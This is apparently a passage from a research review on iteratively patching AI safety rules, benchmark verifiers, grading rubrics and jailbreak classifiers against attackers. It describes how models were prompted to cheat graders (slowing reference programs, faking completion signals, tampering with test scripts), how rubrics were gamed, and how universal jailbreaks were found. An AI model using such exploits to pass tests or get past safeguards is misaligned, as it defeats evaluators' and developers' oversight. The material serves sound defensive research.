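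When Nguyen and colleagues deliberately reversed 10% of the labels, VEPA still improved over time and finished ahead of two systems that keep their rules in ordinary language. This caution makes VEPA slower to respond, however. A patcher following the halving method acts on a single report, while VEPA may wait until enough similar cases have accumulated. Until then, it leaves the new exploit to its fallback, a language model that judges cases no active rule covers.

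### AutoSpec

AutoSpec (Ma et al., June 2026) repairs safety rules for AI agents through counterexample-guided synthesis. People label recordings of agent sessions as safe or unsafe, and the system checks the current rules against them. If the rules miss an unsafe session, AutoSpec broadens them by adding an alternative or dropping a condition. If they flag a safe session, it narrows them by adding a condition or an exception.

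For example, a rule might flag every network call. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that fetch software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule then misses a script that steals credentials through a route it doesn't recognize as a network call. AutoSpec adds a second branch that flags anything that reads credentials and contacts an external host, which covers far more than the one script that prompted it.

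The conditions come from a fixed library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no checks per domain, such as whether a robot is near a danger zone. A logic-based learning program looks for the smallest combination of checks that holds in the missed sessions and not in the false alarms. AutoSpec tries edits based on those checks and keeps the best one if it improves the overall score. If the library has no check that separates the good sessions from the bad ones, AutoSpec won't find the right rule, however many rounds it runs.

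The data covered 191 sessions of an agent running code, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 sessions of a simulated household robot, 52 of them unsafe. Ma and colleagues score the rules with F1, which combines the share of flagged sessions that were unsafe with the share of unsafe sessions that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The experts' original rules scored 0.698 for code and 0.493 for the robot, and AutoSpec's scored 0.980 and 0.933. The code run stopped after four rounds because it had passed its target of 0.95. The robot run stopped at its limit of five rounds, although its score had just risen from 0.885 and might well have risen further.

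The paper presents 0.980 and 0.933 as results on held-out sessions, but this is doubtful for the robot, because its error counts add up to all 52 unsafe sessions in the data. The paper also reports the same two scores for the sessions used for learning. A separate test, with rules learned from 70% of the sessions and tested on the other 30%, is more reliable. In that test, the rules scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robot, and missed about 8% of unsafe code sessions and 11% of unsafe robot sessions. Nobody was attacking the rules, so the loop stopping after a few rounds is not evidence that exploits would stop.

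Ma and colleagues list the number of rules and checks as a measure but don't report it for the final rules. The rule set probably grew, because AutoSpec selects for fewer rules only when candidates are otherwise equal, and three of its four kinds of edit add something.

Growth isn't inevitable in this kind of loop, however. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) also broadens rules after misses and refines them after false alarms, but it deletes unused rules and merges similar ones too. It started with 23 rules for spotting harmful conversations and had 6 after seven rounds, while F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.93. On 652 new conversations, F1 was 0.91. The original 23 rules already caught 94% of harmful conversations but raised many false alarms, so there was a lot to remove. The six merged rules may also contain as many words as the original 23.

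AutoSpec directly tests how much it matters that patches generalize. In one version, Ma and colleagues kept the loop and the feedback but replaced the logic-based learning with a ranking of the checks by simple coverage statistics. The resulting patches fitted little beyond the sessions that had prompted them. On held-out code sessions, this version never flagged a safe session, but it missed 26 unsafe ones and scored 0.480, below the 0.698 that the experts' rules had scored without any patches.

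### When new actions keep arriving

The remaining assumption is that the set of possible actions stays fixed. Suppose the shop adds store credit, then free gifts, then delivery vouchers, and each needs its own cut-off with 1,024 possible positions. With *k* such products there are 1,024^*k* combinations of cut-offs, so the halving bound is 10*k* corrections, or 10 per product. The patcher who blocks one amount at a time could need 1,023 per product. Even the halving total has no limit if the shop never stops adding products.

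In practice, a set of rules sometimes needs additions even when each rule covers many cases. AutoSpec started from rules written for an earlier system, which *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced. In that paper, 25 rules covered 750 risky cases for a code agent and 12 covered 250 for a robot. New kinds of risk needed new rules, although these could reuse some of the existing checks.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on streams that mixed cases from three collections with different kinds of risk. F1 was about 0.86 at the end of a 10-round stream and about 0.87 at the end of a 20-round one. In separate runs on each collection, the share of new cases that VEPA's rules covered kept growing and reached 80% to 89% by the final round. This suggests that a rule set can be patched for varied risks without the patches undoing one another. But the cases were recordings, so no attacker could respond to the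 rules, and VEPA described every action with the same fixed set of fields. A new tool that needed a new field would add candidate rules, and corrections would start again for that part of the specification. The number of corrections would depend on whether the existing rules carried over to the new tool and on how far each patch reached beyond the case that prompted it.

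## Experiments that attack and patch automated graders

Automated graders make it possible to run an experiment that AutoSpec and VEPA did not include, in which an attacker responds to each patch. A grader is a small specification, an AI model can attack it hundreds of times, and the score shows immediately whether an attack worked. Three projects from 2026 ran the patch loop on graders and attacked the patched versions again. Some of the graders were verifiers, and others were rubrics, which are weighted lists of what an answer should contain and avoid. A language model judges answers against the rubric.

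### How the hacker-fixer loop searches

Zhong and colleagues first measured how common exploits were. They gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the task. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%, although they could read only the task description, not the verifier.

The team then ran its hacker, fixer and solver on two benchmarks. The hacker gets three tries per round and reads a summary of what failed before each retry. If the solver fails on a patched task, the fixer gets the solver's error log and tries again. Each task goes through at most ten rounds of attack.

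Letting a weak hacker read the verifier's code, which an agent taking the test normally can't do, helps it find more exploits. On the KernelBench benchmark, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and the verifier calculates the speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. On one task, hackers with access to the verifier twice found that they could slow down the reference program instead of speeding up their own, and one such attack produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. No hacker found this approach in 49 attempts without access.

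The loop also has a shared pool of patches. All KernelBench tasks use the same verifier code, so a fix for one task usually suits the others. Fixers add patches that don't depend on a particular task to the pool. When the pool has a new patch, the other tasks import it and skip the attack for that round.

### Zero held-out attacks on KernelBench

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 first-level tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the matrix multiplication task's verifier against held-out attacks by two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In hinted attacks, the attacker received a description of one of 15 exploits published by other teams, while in unhinted attacks it received only the instruction to cheat.

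The verifier that came out of the loop had a serious fault, which was that it accepted no honest solutions at all. This was the run in which the team had checked patches against only a single reference solution. Afterward, they showed the fixer an honest program that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer took out two defenses, and the team took the same two out of the verifiers from earlier rounds. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without that relaxation:

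| Verifier | Hinted attacks that worked | Unhinted attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, unrelaxed | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, unrelaxed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 11, unrelaxed | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Final round, unrelaxed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
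| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

From round 8 onward, the relaxed verifier blocked every held-out attack and accepted nearly every honest solution. When Claude Opus 4.7 made the same attacks, their success rate also fell to zero.

The rebound in attack success at round 5 appears only in the relaxed version. At that stage, the unrelaxed verifier was stopping most attacks with the same two defenses that rejected honest work. By round 8, other patches could stop the attacks without them. Why the relaxed verifier did worse at round 5 than at round 2 is less clear, but an over-broad patch may have replaced a narrower one in between.

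The zeros also depend on how Zhong and colleagues tested. They generated the held-out attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. They argue that an attacker who can't see the verifier and gets no feedback would have submitted the same programs anyway. That is reasonable, but the test doesn't cover an attacker who can learn why an attempt failed and try again.

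The loop's own hacker could do that, and it was still finding new exploits when the team stopped the run after 14 rounds and about 24 hours. The same verifier had therefore converged against a fixed set of attacks but not against an attacker that kept adapting.

Over the run, fixers working on 45 tasks added 171 changes to the pool. The final verifier for matrix multiplication kept code from 15 of them, all written for other tasks. This code forms six layers of defense:

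- separate processes for the reference program and the submission
- saved copies of standard functions that a submission might replace
- limits on how far a submission can inspect the grader while it runs
- a check for submissions that postpone their work until the timer has stopped
- stricter timing
- unpredictable random inputs

Like the general discount cap in the shop, each layer addresses a kind of attack rather than a single exploit. Most of the 171 changes are absent from this verifier, so fixers evidently replaced or ignored much of the earlier work. However, Zhong and colleagues don't report the verifier's length at each round, and 15 surviving changes could still add up to more code than the original had.

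### Premature declarations of robustness

Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop without verifier access, without the pool, and without either. With neither, the hacker failed three times in a row at round 2, so the loop stopped and classified the verifier as robust. On the patched verifier, 20% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted attacks still worked, as did 52% of its hinted ones, compared with 62% on the original verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded with 44% of hinted and 61% of unhinted attacks, the same rates as before the patches.

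With only the pool, the loop stopped at round 5, and 6% of Gemini's hinted attacks still worked. With only verifier access, it stopped at round 8, and 2% still worked. With both, the loop never met its stopping condition, and only this version's verifier (after relaxation) blocked every held-out attack.

The sooner a run met the loop's criterion for success, the weaker its verifier was. Four runs on one verifier are not many, but the pattern makes sense. Three failures in a row can mean that no exploits are left or that this hacker can't find any more, and a poorly equipped hacker runs out of exploits sooner. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how many exploits remain undiscovered, which the stopping rule doesn't provide.

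### Honest work that patched verifiers reject

In the KernelBench run, a fixer nearly corrected the over-blocking. At round 11, while importing patches from the pool, it wrote an honest program to test them, saw the program fail, and narrowed the defense responsible. The verifier then accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions and still blocked every held-out attack. It accepted only 22% of Claude's, because the second over-broad defense remained, which broke a programming style Claude tends to use. In the next two rounds, the fixer used the pool to import the broad version of the first defense again, from tasks where nobody had run such a test, and acceptance went back to 0%.

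On Terminal Bench, whose tasks cover many kinds of command-line work, Zhong and colleagues used a model as the solver. They patched 77 tasks and attacked them again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its success rate fell from 39% to 17% for unhinted attacks and from 50% to 39% for hinted ones. The pass rate for its honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, agents had to debug a statistical model, and the hacker had faked the signal that the model had finished fitting. The fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test stopped the fake but also rejected honest agents that had fixed the model in a different, legitimate way.

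A solver model makes such errors less likely but can't rule them out, because each patch only has to let one honest attempt through. If a patch wrongly blocks a third of honest approaches, a single attempt will miss the fault about two times in three, and several such patches can accumulate on one task.

The averages also understate the danger of the hinted attacks, because an attacker needs only one working exploit. All eight hinted exploits interfered with programs that the test script relied on. Every task was vulnerable to at least one of them before patching, and 92% of tasks still were afterward.

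In the version of the loop with the pool but no verifier access, patching made these exploits more effective. The success rate of hinted attacks rose from 43% to 51%, excluding attempts that a judge considered honest. Zhong and colleagues think that the hacker never tried this kind of attack, so no fixer had a reason to block it, while patches against other attacks added scripts that this kind could exploit. This is direct evidence that patches can create new vulnerabilities, though it comes from only one of the three versions they tested on this benchmark.

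Differences in the effort spent on each specification probably explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks. On KernelBench, hackers working on up to 100 tasks were all attacking essentially one verifier, and every useful fix applied to all the tasks. Terminal Bench tasks had different tests and shared only some setup code, so each specification received far fewer attacks. But Terminal Bench also has a weakness that more rounds would not have removed.

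### Flaws in the design

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that reads a benchmark's code, looks for flaws and constructs an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and may not alter the benchmark beforehand. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. A coding agent then patched each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked the patched version from scratch.

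In almost every case, the patches stopped the original exploit. A team that tested only the exploit it had just patched would have concluded that the work was done. The renewed attack gave a very different picture:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Exploitable tasks before patching | After one round of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web navigation | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 100% | 8% |
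| AgentBench | Mixed | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Network management | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 100% | 100% |

Only the first four fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues continued with those four. After three rounds in total, BenchJack could exploit no tasks on WebArena or OSWorld and under 10% on the other two. They chose these four because the first patches had worked on them, so the result doesn't suggest the other six would have improved with more rounds.

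According to Wang and colleagues, the remaining flaws on those six are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". The best predictor of whether patches held was whether the agent could tamper with what the grader reads. If the agent and the grader run in the same container (a sealed-off computing environment) with the same permissions, the agent can change the files, tools or results the grade depends on, including any patch made inside the container. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the patch protected the channel that carried the test results, but the agent could still replace the program that wrote them.

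The two versions of SWE-bench are useful to compare because both test agents on repairing real software. The patches for SWE-bench Pro moved the final reading of results outside the agent's container, made the grader's working files read-only and cut off the network. The main patch for SWE-bench Verified rejected submissions that touched certain files, but BenchJack got the same effect through an ordinary file that was not on the list, another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. After patching, the exploit rate was 23% for SWE-bench Pro and 80% for SWE-bench Verified.

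A similar difference shows up in graders that ran the agent's text as code. On four benchmarks, the patches replaced this step with a strict parser or a short list of permitted operations, and those patches held. The patched NetArena grader still ran the agent's code and only removed some commands, and BenchJack found another exploit that used the remaining ones.

But separation is not sufficient. The patched MLE-bench keeps its private answers out of the agent's container, but the agent can work out most of them from publicly available data, which no change to the grading code can make private. The predictor also needs a test on new benchmarks, because Wang and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results of these ten. They list AgentBench and OSWorld on both sides because each separates only some parts of the grading.

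Another problem with some tasks is that the grader can't observe the difference between success and cheating. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal Bench task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. An ordinary deletion leaves the same visible state within the container. In learning theory terms, the right rule is not among the candidates, because every rule the verifier could apply gives both cases the same verdict.

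Zeng and colleagues start with the redesign, moving grading out of the agent's environment before any attack. A hacker can then work only through the outputs passed to the grader or the way the grader checks them, and the patch loop deals with the attacks that are still possible.

BenchJack's loop has an attacker and a defender but no solver, so nothing in it checks that honest work still passes. Two of its patches would probably fail such a check. In one MLE-bench competition, a perfect score equals the gold-medal threshold. The patch requires a score above the threshold, so the exploit now gets silver, but so would an honest agent with a perfect answer. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to report this. The patch requires an agent to take three other actions first. BenchJack met this requirement with idle actions, while an honest agent that recognized the problem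 immediately would lose the point. The zeros on WebArena and OSWorld may therefore partly reflect over-blocking, as with the unrelaxed KernelBench verifier, which reached zero by rejecting every submission.

### Rubrics that a useless answer can satisfy

Many tasks, such as writing a discharge summary for a patient, have no result that code can check. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on such tasks with rubrics that another model had written. Nearly 99% of those rubrics were exploitable. A typical weak criterion credits an answer that "mentions" why doctors shouldn't miss a certain collarbone injury. The repaired version requires the answer to report that about 30% of such injuries compress structures in the chest.

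Before a task enters training, an adversary reads its rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The rubric passes if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher than the useless one. Otherwise, the system rewrites the task and rubric together, up to twice, and adopts a rewrite only if the useless answer's score minus the honest answer's is smaller after a new attack.

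In the main run, the system adopted rewrites for 2,796 tasks, and the adversary's average lead on them fell from 0.43 to 0.01. This is a large improvement, but deliberately useless answers still scored about as well as honest ones on average. The honest answer came out ahead on 33% of these tasks and reached the 0.20 margin on only 22%. Part of the fall also comes from how the system selects rewrites. Scores vary from one attack to the next, so a system that keeps only the rewrites with a smaller measured lead will keep some whose lead was smaller by chance.

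Repairs continue during training. When the model being trained games a rubric, the system adds criteria that distinguish the model's answer from a better one, then attacks the rubric again. After the first patch, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). The system patched those too, then stopped because it allows two rounds per case. Dai and colleagues consider the continuing exploits useful because each one gives the next round a concrete target.

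The training set also included every repaired task, even those the adversary could still beat. The trained model scored 0.533 on a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, compared with 0.506 for a version of the system without the adversary. The gain is modest and seems to rest on one training run for each version, but it suggests that patching can improve a rubric even when many exploits remain.

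An AI auditor later classified 12,147 exploits from the training runs. In a third of them, the answer contained wrong or unsafe material that no criterion penalized, and 29% were caused by loose wording. Another 17% were false alarms, in which the supposedly better answer was no better. In the run on legal and financial tasks, false alarms rose from 19% of cases in the first half of training to 30% in the second, while loose wording fell from 26% to 16%. As real flaws become scarcer, a loop like this applies more of its patches to rubrics that were not at fault.

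The repairs caused few problems. The auditor found only 44 further cases in which an answer exploited criteria left over from an earlier repair. This is a far better result than that of the Terminal Bench patches that helped the attackers. The reason may be that a new rubric criterion adds no machinery that an attacker could take over.

The rubrics got longer. The main run added 1,451 criteria to 287 tasks, about five each, where most rubrics had started with three or four. A cap of twelve criteria limited further growth.

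The system also kept general guidance for the model that writes the individual rubrics, and revised it as exploits came in. After seventeen versions, the guidance had settled into twelve short instructions. For example, they forbid verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses", and require each criterion to state a specific claim that a judge can check. The short list is weak evidence of consolidation. The guidance could not have grown much, because the system limited it to 2,400 characters and restored an earlier version whenever a new one did clearly worse. It also didn't replace the thousands of individual repairs, which continued throughout.

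### Which kinds of convergence appeared

Convergence in exploits appeared on KernelBench, WebArena and OSWorld, but in each case only against the attacker used in the experiment. On the rubrics, new exploits stayed common but raised scores by less. None of the three senses of convergence covers this smaller gain, though a developer who trains a model on a rubric may care more about how much an exploit raises the score than about how many exploits there are.

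There is less evidence that what a verifier accepts converges. From round 8 to the end of the KernelBench run, the success rate of held-out attacks stayed at zero, but edits to the unrelaxed verifier took it from rejecting all of Gemini's honest solutions to accepting nearly all of them and back again. Wang and colleagues report no comparable figures for honest work.

None of the three projects published length counts for each round. The rubrics grew toward a length cap and the guidance stayed under one, so neither shows how length would have changed without a limit.

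Whether patching works depends largely on whether the agent can reach the grader and how much the attacker knows about it. KernelBench looks like an exception to the rule about separation, because patches stopped every held-out attack even though its verifier has to run the agent's program to time it. But those attackers couldn't read the verifier. The loop's own hacker could read it for most of the run, and it kept finding exploits. The Terminal Bench results fit the same explanation. Unhinted attackers who couldn't see the patched tests succeeded 17% of the time, while BenchJack, which could read the patched code, exploited 95% of tasks on its version of the benchmark.

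Moving the grader out of reach works less well when a judge scores answers against a rubric, because the judge has to read each answer. A chatbot also has to read an attacker's message before it can apply any rule to it, so developers who patch against jailbreaks can't rely on separation alone.

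## Patching language models against jailbreaks

Developers who learn of a new jailbreak can train the model to refuse the kind of request that got through, or they can change the software around the model. They can retrain classifiers, which are models that block prompts and responses that look harmful, or add a rule to a guardrail, which checks each message against a written list. Only the guardrail necessarily gets longer. Training a model on 4,000 more examples doesn't change its size, and its specification may already have forbidden the behavior.

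### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are trained from a written list of the kinds of content that a model may and may not produce. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call this list a constitution. (It is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.) For chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted. A language model turns these categories into example prompts and responses, then varies them, for instance by translating them or imitating known jailbreaks. The team trains one classifier on the prompts and another on the responses. To cover a new danger, they edit the categories and generate the examples again, though a new style of attack may need only new examples.

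In the first public test, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most requests in a subject area, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One reported jailbreak seemed to work, but only because a software error had released a little text after the classifier flagged it.

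The system in that contest refused far more often than later versions, so over-blocking probably accounts for some of its strength. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from different systems, and nobody showed that one system had both the strength of the first and the low refusal rate of the second.

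Further testing turned up universal jailbreaks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trace them to a weakness in the design. One classifier checked prompts and another checked responses, but neither checked a response in light of its prompt. The team replaced both with a single classifier that follows the whole exchange. It was the existing kind of prompt classifier, trained in the usual way, except that it also received the response.

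The next two versions mainly reduced the computation the system needs. A light check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the last version, the light check is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity. In the table, a break is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and universal if it did so for all eight.

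| Version | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Of these, universal | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Light classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

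Between the first version and the last, serious breaks per query fell by almost three-quarters, and cost fell too. Refusals also fell, so over-blocking can't explain the improvement. The main repair changed the classifier's input, so it needed no new rule.

The size of the improvement is less certain. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer versions together had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the first version's rate, and this combined result is stronger evidence than the result from any one of them. The comparison is imperfect because the protected model changed between some versions, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards for the third.

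The time needed to find a break did not rise steadily from version to version. The four universal jailbreaks of the first version took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one for the second took 100 hours. Serious breaks of the third version took an average of 33 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last version and found one serious break, which took 30 hours.

The zero for the third version also reflects only what contest participants found. Experts outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for it, although Cunningham and colleagues write that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

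A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested the model on a set of hard science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Both drops are large for someone who wants reliable instructions, but the gap between them suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce answer quality less.

### Expert time per jailbreak

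Anthropic has tested its own systems, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has tested those of several companies. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts at the institute searched for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. They found one in 10 minutes on the first system and in over 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

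The experts used an already public attack on the first system but had to invent one for the second. Part of the forty-fold rise is therefore the difference between looking up an exploit and discovering one, and a developer can achieve that part by patching every attack already in circulation. Further increases would have to come from making new attacks harder to find.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, though finding one now takes more hours. This still counts as progress toward convergence in exploits, because the same effort produces fewer jailbreaks, even if there are always more to find.

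The increase is very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives the example of a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours to break. Developers had concentrated their classifiers and training on a narrow set of dangers, and a patch for one subject gave little protection on the others.

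Smarter models don't explain the increase either. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so test scores explain about a tenth of the variation in resistance). Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment by companies. If that is right, a company's models could stop getting harder to attack when it moves its engineers to other work.

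Attackers improve too. Davies says every advance by defenders over two years led his team to build more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it". The 7 hours therefore applies only to one team at one date. The same team might need less time today against the same system, and a novice would have needed far longer.

A universal jailbreak also only has to be found once. After someone has spent the 7 hours finding it, other people can reuse the method with little effort until the developer patches it. How much protection the 7 hours provides depends on how fast the method spreads and how fast the developer notices, and the institute's figures include neither. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't patch the copies other people hold, so patching ends at release and any remaining exploits stay in those copies.

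The UK AI Security Institute offers a modest argument for making jailbreaks harder anyway. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach developers with weak safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point when misuse becomes easy, giving governments and defenders time to prepare.

### Models released in 2026

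One jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was available again by the start of July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", but this figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks variants of the technique.

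Later that month, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measured what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, so the difference comes from the models and their safeguards, not the testers' effort. An attacker who doesn't care which model helps will use the one that is cheapest to jailbreak, and that cost had hardly risen.

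Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is a narrower claim than having found no jailbreaks. Anthropic also acknowledges that the model's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless and borderline requests, because it chose a wider safety margin for a model that is better at hacking. The classifiers block such requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Claude Opus 5's.

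Anthropic has also changed what the safeguards allow. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not. Anthropic also offers the same model to vetted organizations as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. This spares some legitimate users the over-blocking without loosening the limits for everyone. The content of the rules was therefore still changing in September, even though the company had no critical break to patch.

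### ARES and the last few failures

Deployed systems change in many ways at once, so controlled experiments give a clearer view of what one round of patching does. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) patches a small language model through training. A second model, called a reward model, scores the first model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives harmful answers high scores, more training can make the problem worse. ARES therefore attacks both models, using requests that a third model composes from a fixed catalog of components. It more often uses components that have worked before.

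Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first and then train the language model against it. They mix in general examples to preserve the language model's abilities and other examples to discourage over-refusal. In the first round, 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure in one or both models, compared with 4.3% after the repairs. The patches consisted of 4,000 training examples, so no written rule changed.

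They argue that trying to eliminate the remaining 4.3% would do more harm than good. Many of these failures involve ambiguous requests, where people could disagree about whether an answer is helpful or harmful. A model that learns to refuse all of them will also refuse many legitimate requests that look similar. Without consistent verdicts on these cases, the developer can only choose whether to err toward refusing or toward answering.

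This explanation is plausible, but Liang and colleagues don't report a third round that tests it. The closest evidence comes from a version of the model that they trained without the examples against over-refusal. Its share of safe answers on one set of harmful requests rose from 97% to 99%, while its wrongful refusals on a set of harmless requests rose from 10% to 19%.

Another of their comparisons suggests that the trade-off between safety and over-refusal isn't fixed. They patched only the language model, using attacks from either ARES or an older system called APRT. After patching with ARES attacks, the model answered 94% of harmful requests safely and wrongly refused 9% of harmless ones. With APRT attacks, the figures were 92% and 19%. Better-chosen examples improved both numbers, much as Anthropic's redesigned classifier did, so better patches might eliminate some of the last 4.3% without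 increasing over-refusal.

The 4.3% is also specific to this attacker. As with the patched verifiers, the loop converged against the attacker used in it. This attacker's catalog covers only single text messages, and Liang and colleagues say the method isn't designed to stop some other known types of jailbreak.

### RvB and a growing rule list

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) patch a written list of guardrail rules and leave the models unchanged. An attacker gets up to 30 attempts to make a weakly protected chat model answer each harmful request. Another model then reads the successful attacks, looks for what they have in common and writes general rules against them. The team adds these to the existing rules and checks the longer list against harmless prompts before the next round.

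Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests on which the guardrail held rose from 0% to 45%. The average number of attempts per successful break rose from 1.5 to 11.1, not counting requests on which the attacker failed. If each of those took all 30 attempts, the attacker made about 36 attempts per success in the fourth round, 24 times as many as at the start.

But 55% of the requests still got through, and the attempts were cheap. Huang and colleagues estimate that the model calls for the whole fourth round, including the defender's, cost $4.31, compared with $1.00 for the first. Attacks can therefore become much more expensive in relative terms and still be something anyone can afford.

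The number of rules in the guardrail kept growing because the procedure adds rules each round and never removes any. Huang and colleagues don't report the final number, so their results can't show whether each round needed fewer new rules than the last. The rules do seem to have been fairly general. Later versions of the guardrail also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, so the patches weren't reopening old exploits, and the guardrail blocked few harmless prompts. However, a model wrote those harmless prompts, and real users' requests may be more unusual.

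The attacker in the opening round got past the initial guardrail every time, yet that guardrail blocked 96% of the prompts from one public jailbreak collection. The final guardrail blocked 99%, so testing on that collection alone would have shown only a slight improvement to a nearly perfect guardrail. Defenses that do well on fixed attacks often fail once attackers adapt, and Cunningham and colleagues likewise write that adversaries typically develop new attacks to get around defenses that used to work.

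Huang and colleagues also used the method to repair ten security flaws in a web application. After five rounds, it had fixed 90% of them without disabling the service. A comparison system with no attacker disabled the service in up to 60% of cases. Huang and colleagues attribute the method's success to the attack reports, which showed the patching model exactly what to change. Adding an attacker can therefore reduce over-blocking as well as find exploits, at least when its reports are specific.

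### AgentPolicyForge and a growing store of attacks

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) keep the written policies fixed and retrain the model that enforces them. The policies restrict how an AI agent may use its permitted tools. For example, it may make transfers, but none above $500. An attacker writes requests meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, and a guard model judges each action before it happens. After each of ten rounds, they retrain the guard on a balanced set of violations and legitimate actions, including ones it had misjudged.

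The attacker draws on a store of strategies, which started with 18. A new strategy enters the store only after a trial. Most have to produce breaks that the attacker wouldn't otherwise have found, while exploratory ones only have to avoid reducing the number. The store had grown to 25 by the end. To find out whether this growth mattered, Shang and colleagues trained a second guard in the same way against the original 18 strategies. They tested the guards on scenarios similar to those in training and on scenarios from new groups:

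| Guard | Attack success, similar scenarios | Over-blocking, similar scenarios | Attack success, new groups | Over-blocking, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| Ten rounds, 18 strategies throughout | 10.8% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Ten rounds, store growing to 25 | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

Training against the original store accounts for most of the improvement. The seven extra strategies lowered the attack success rate by a further 2.6 percentage points on similar scenarios. On new groups, the difference was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

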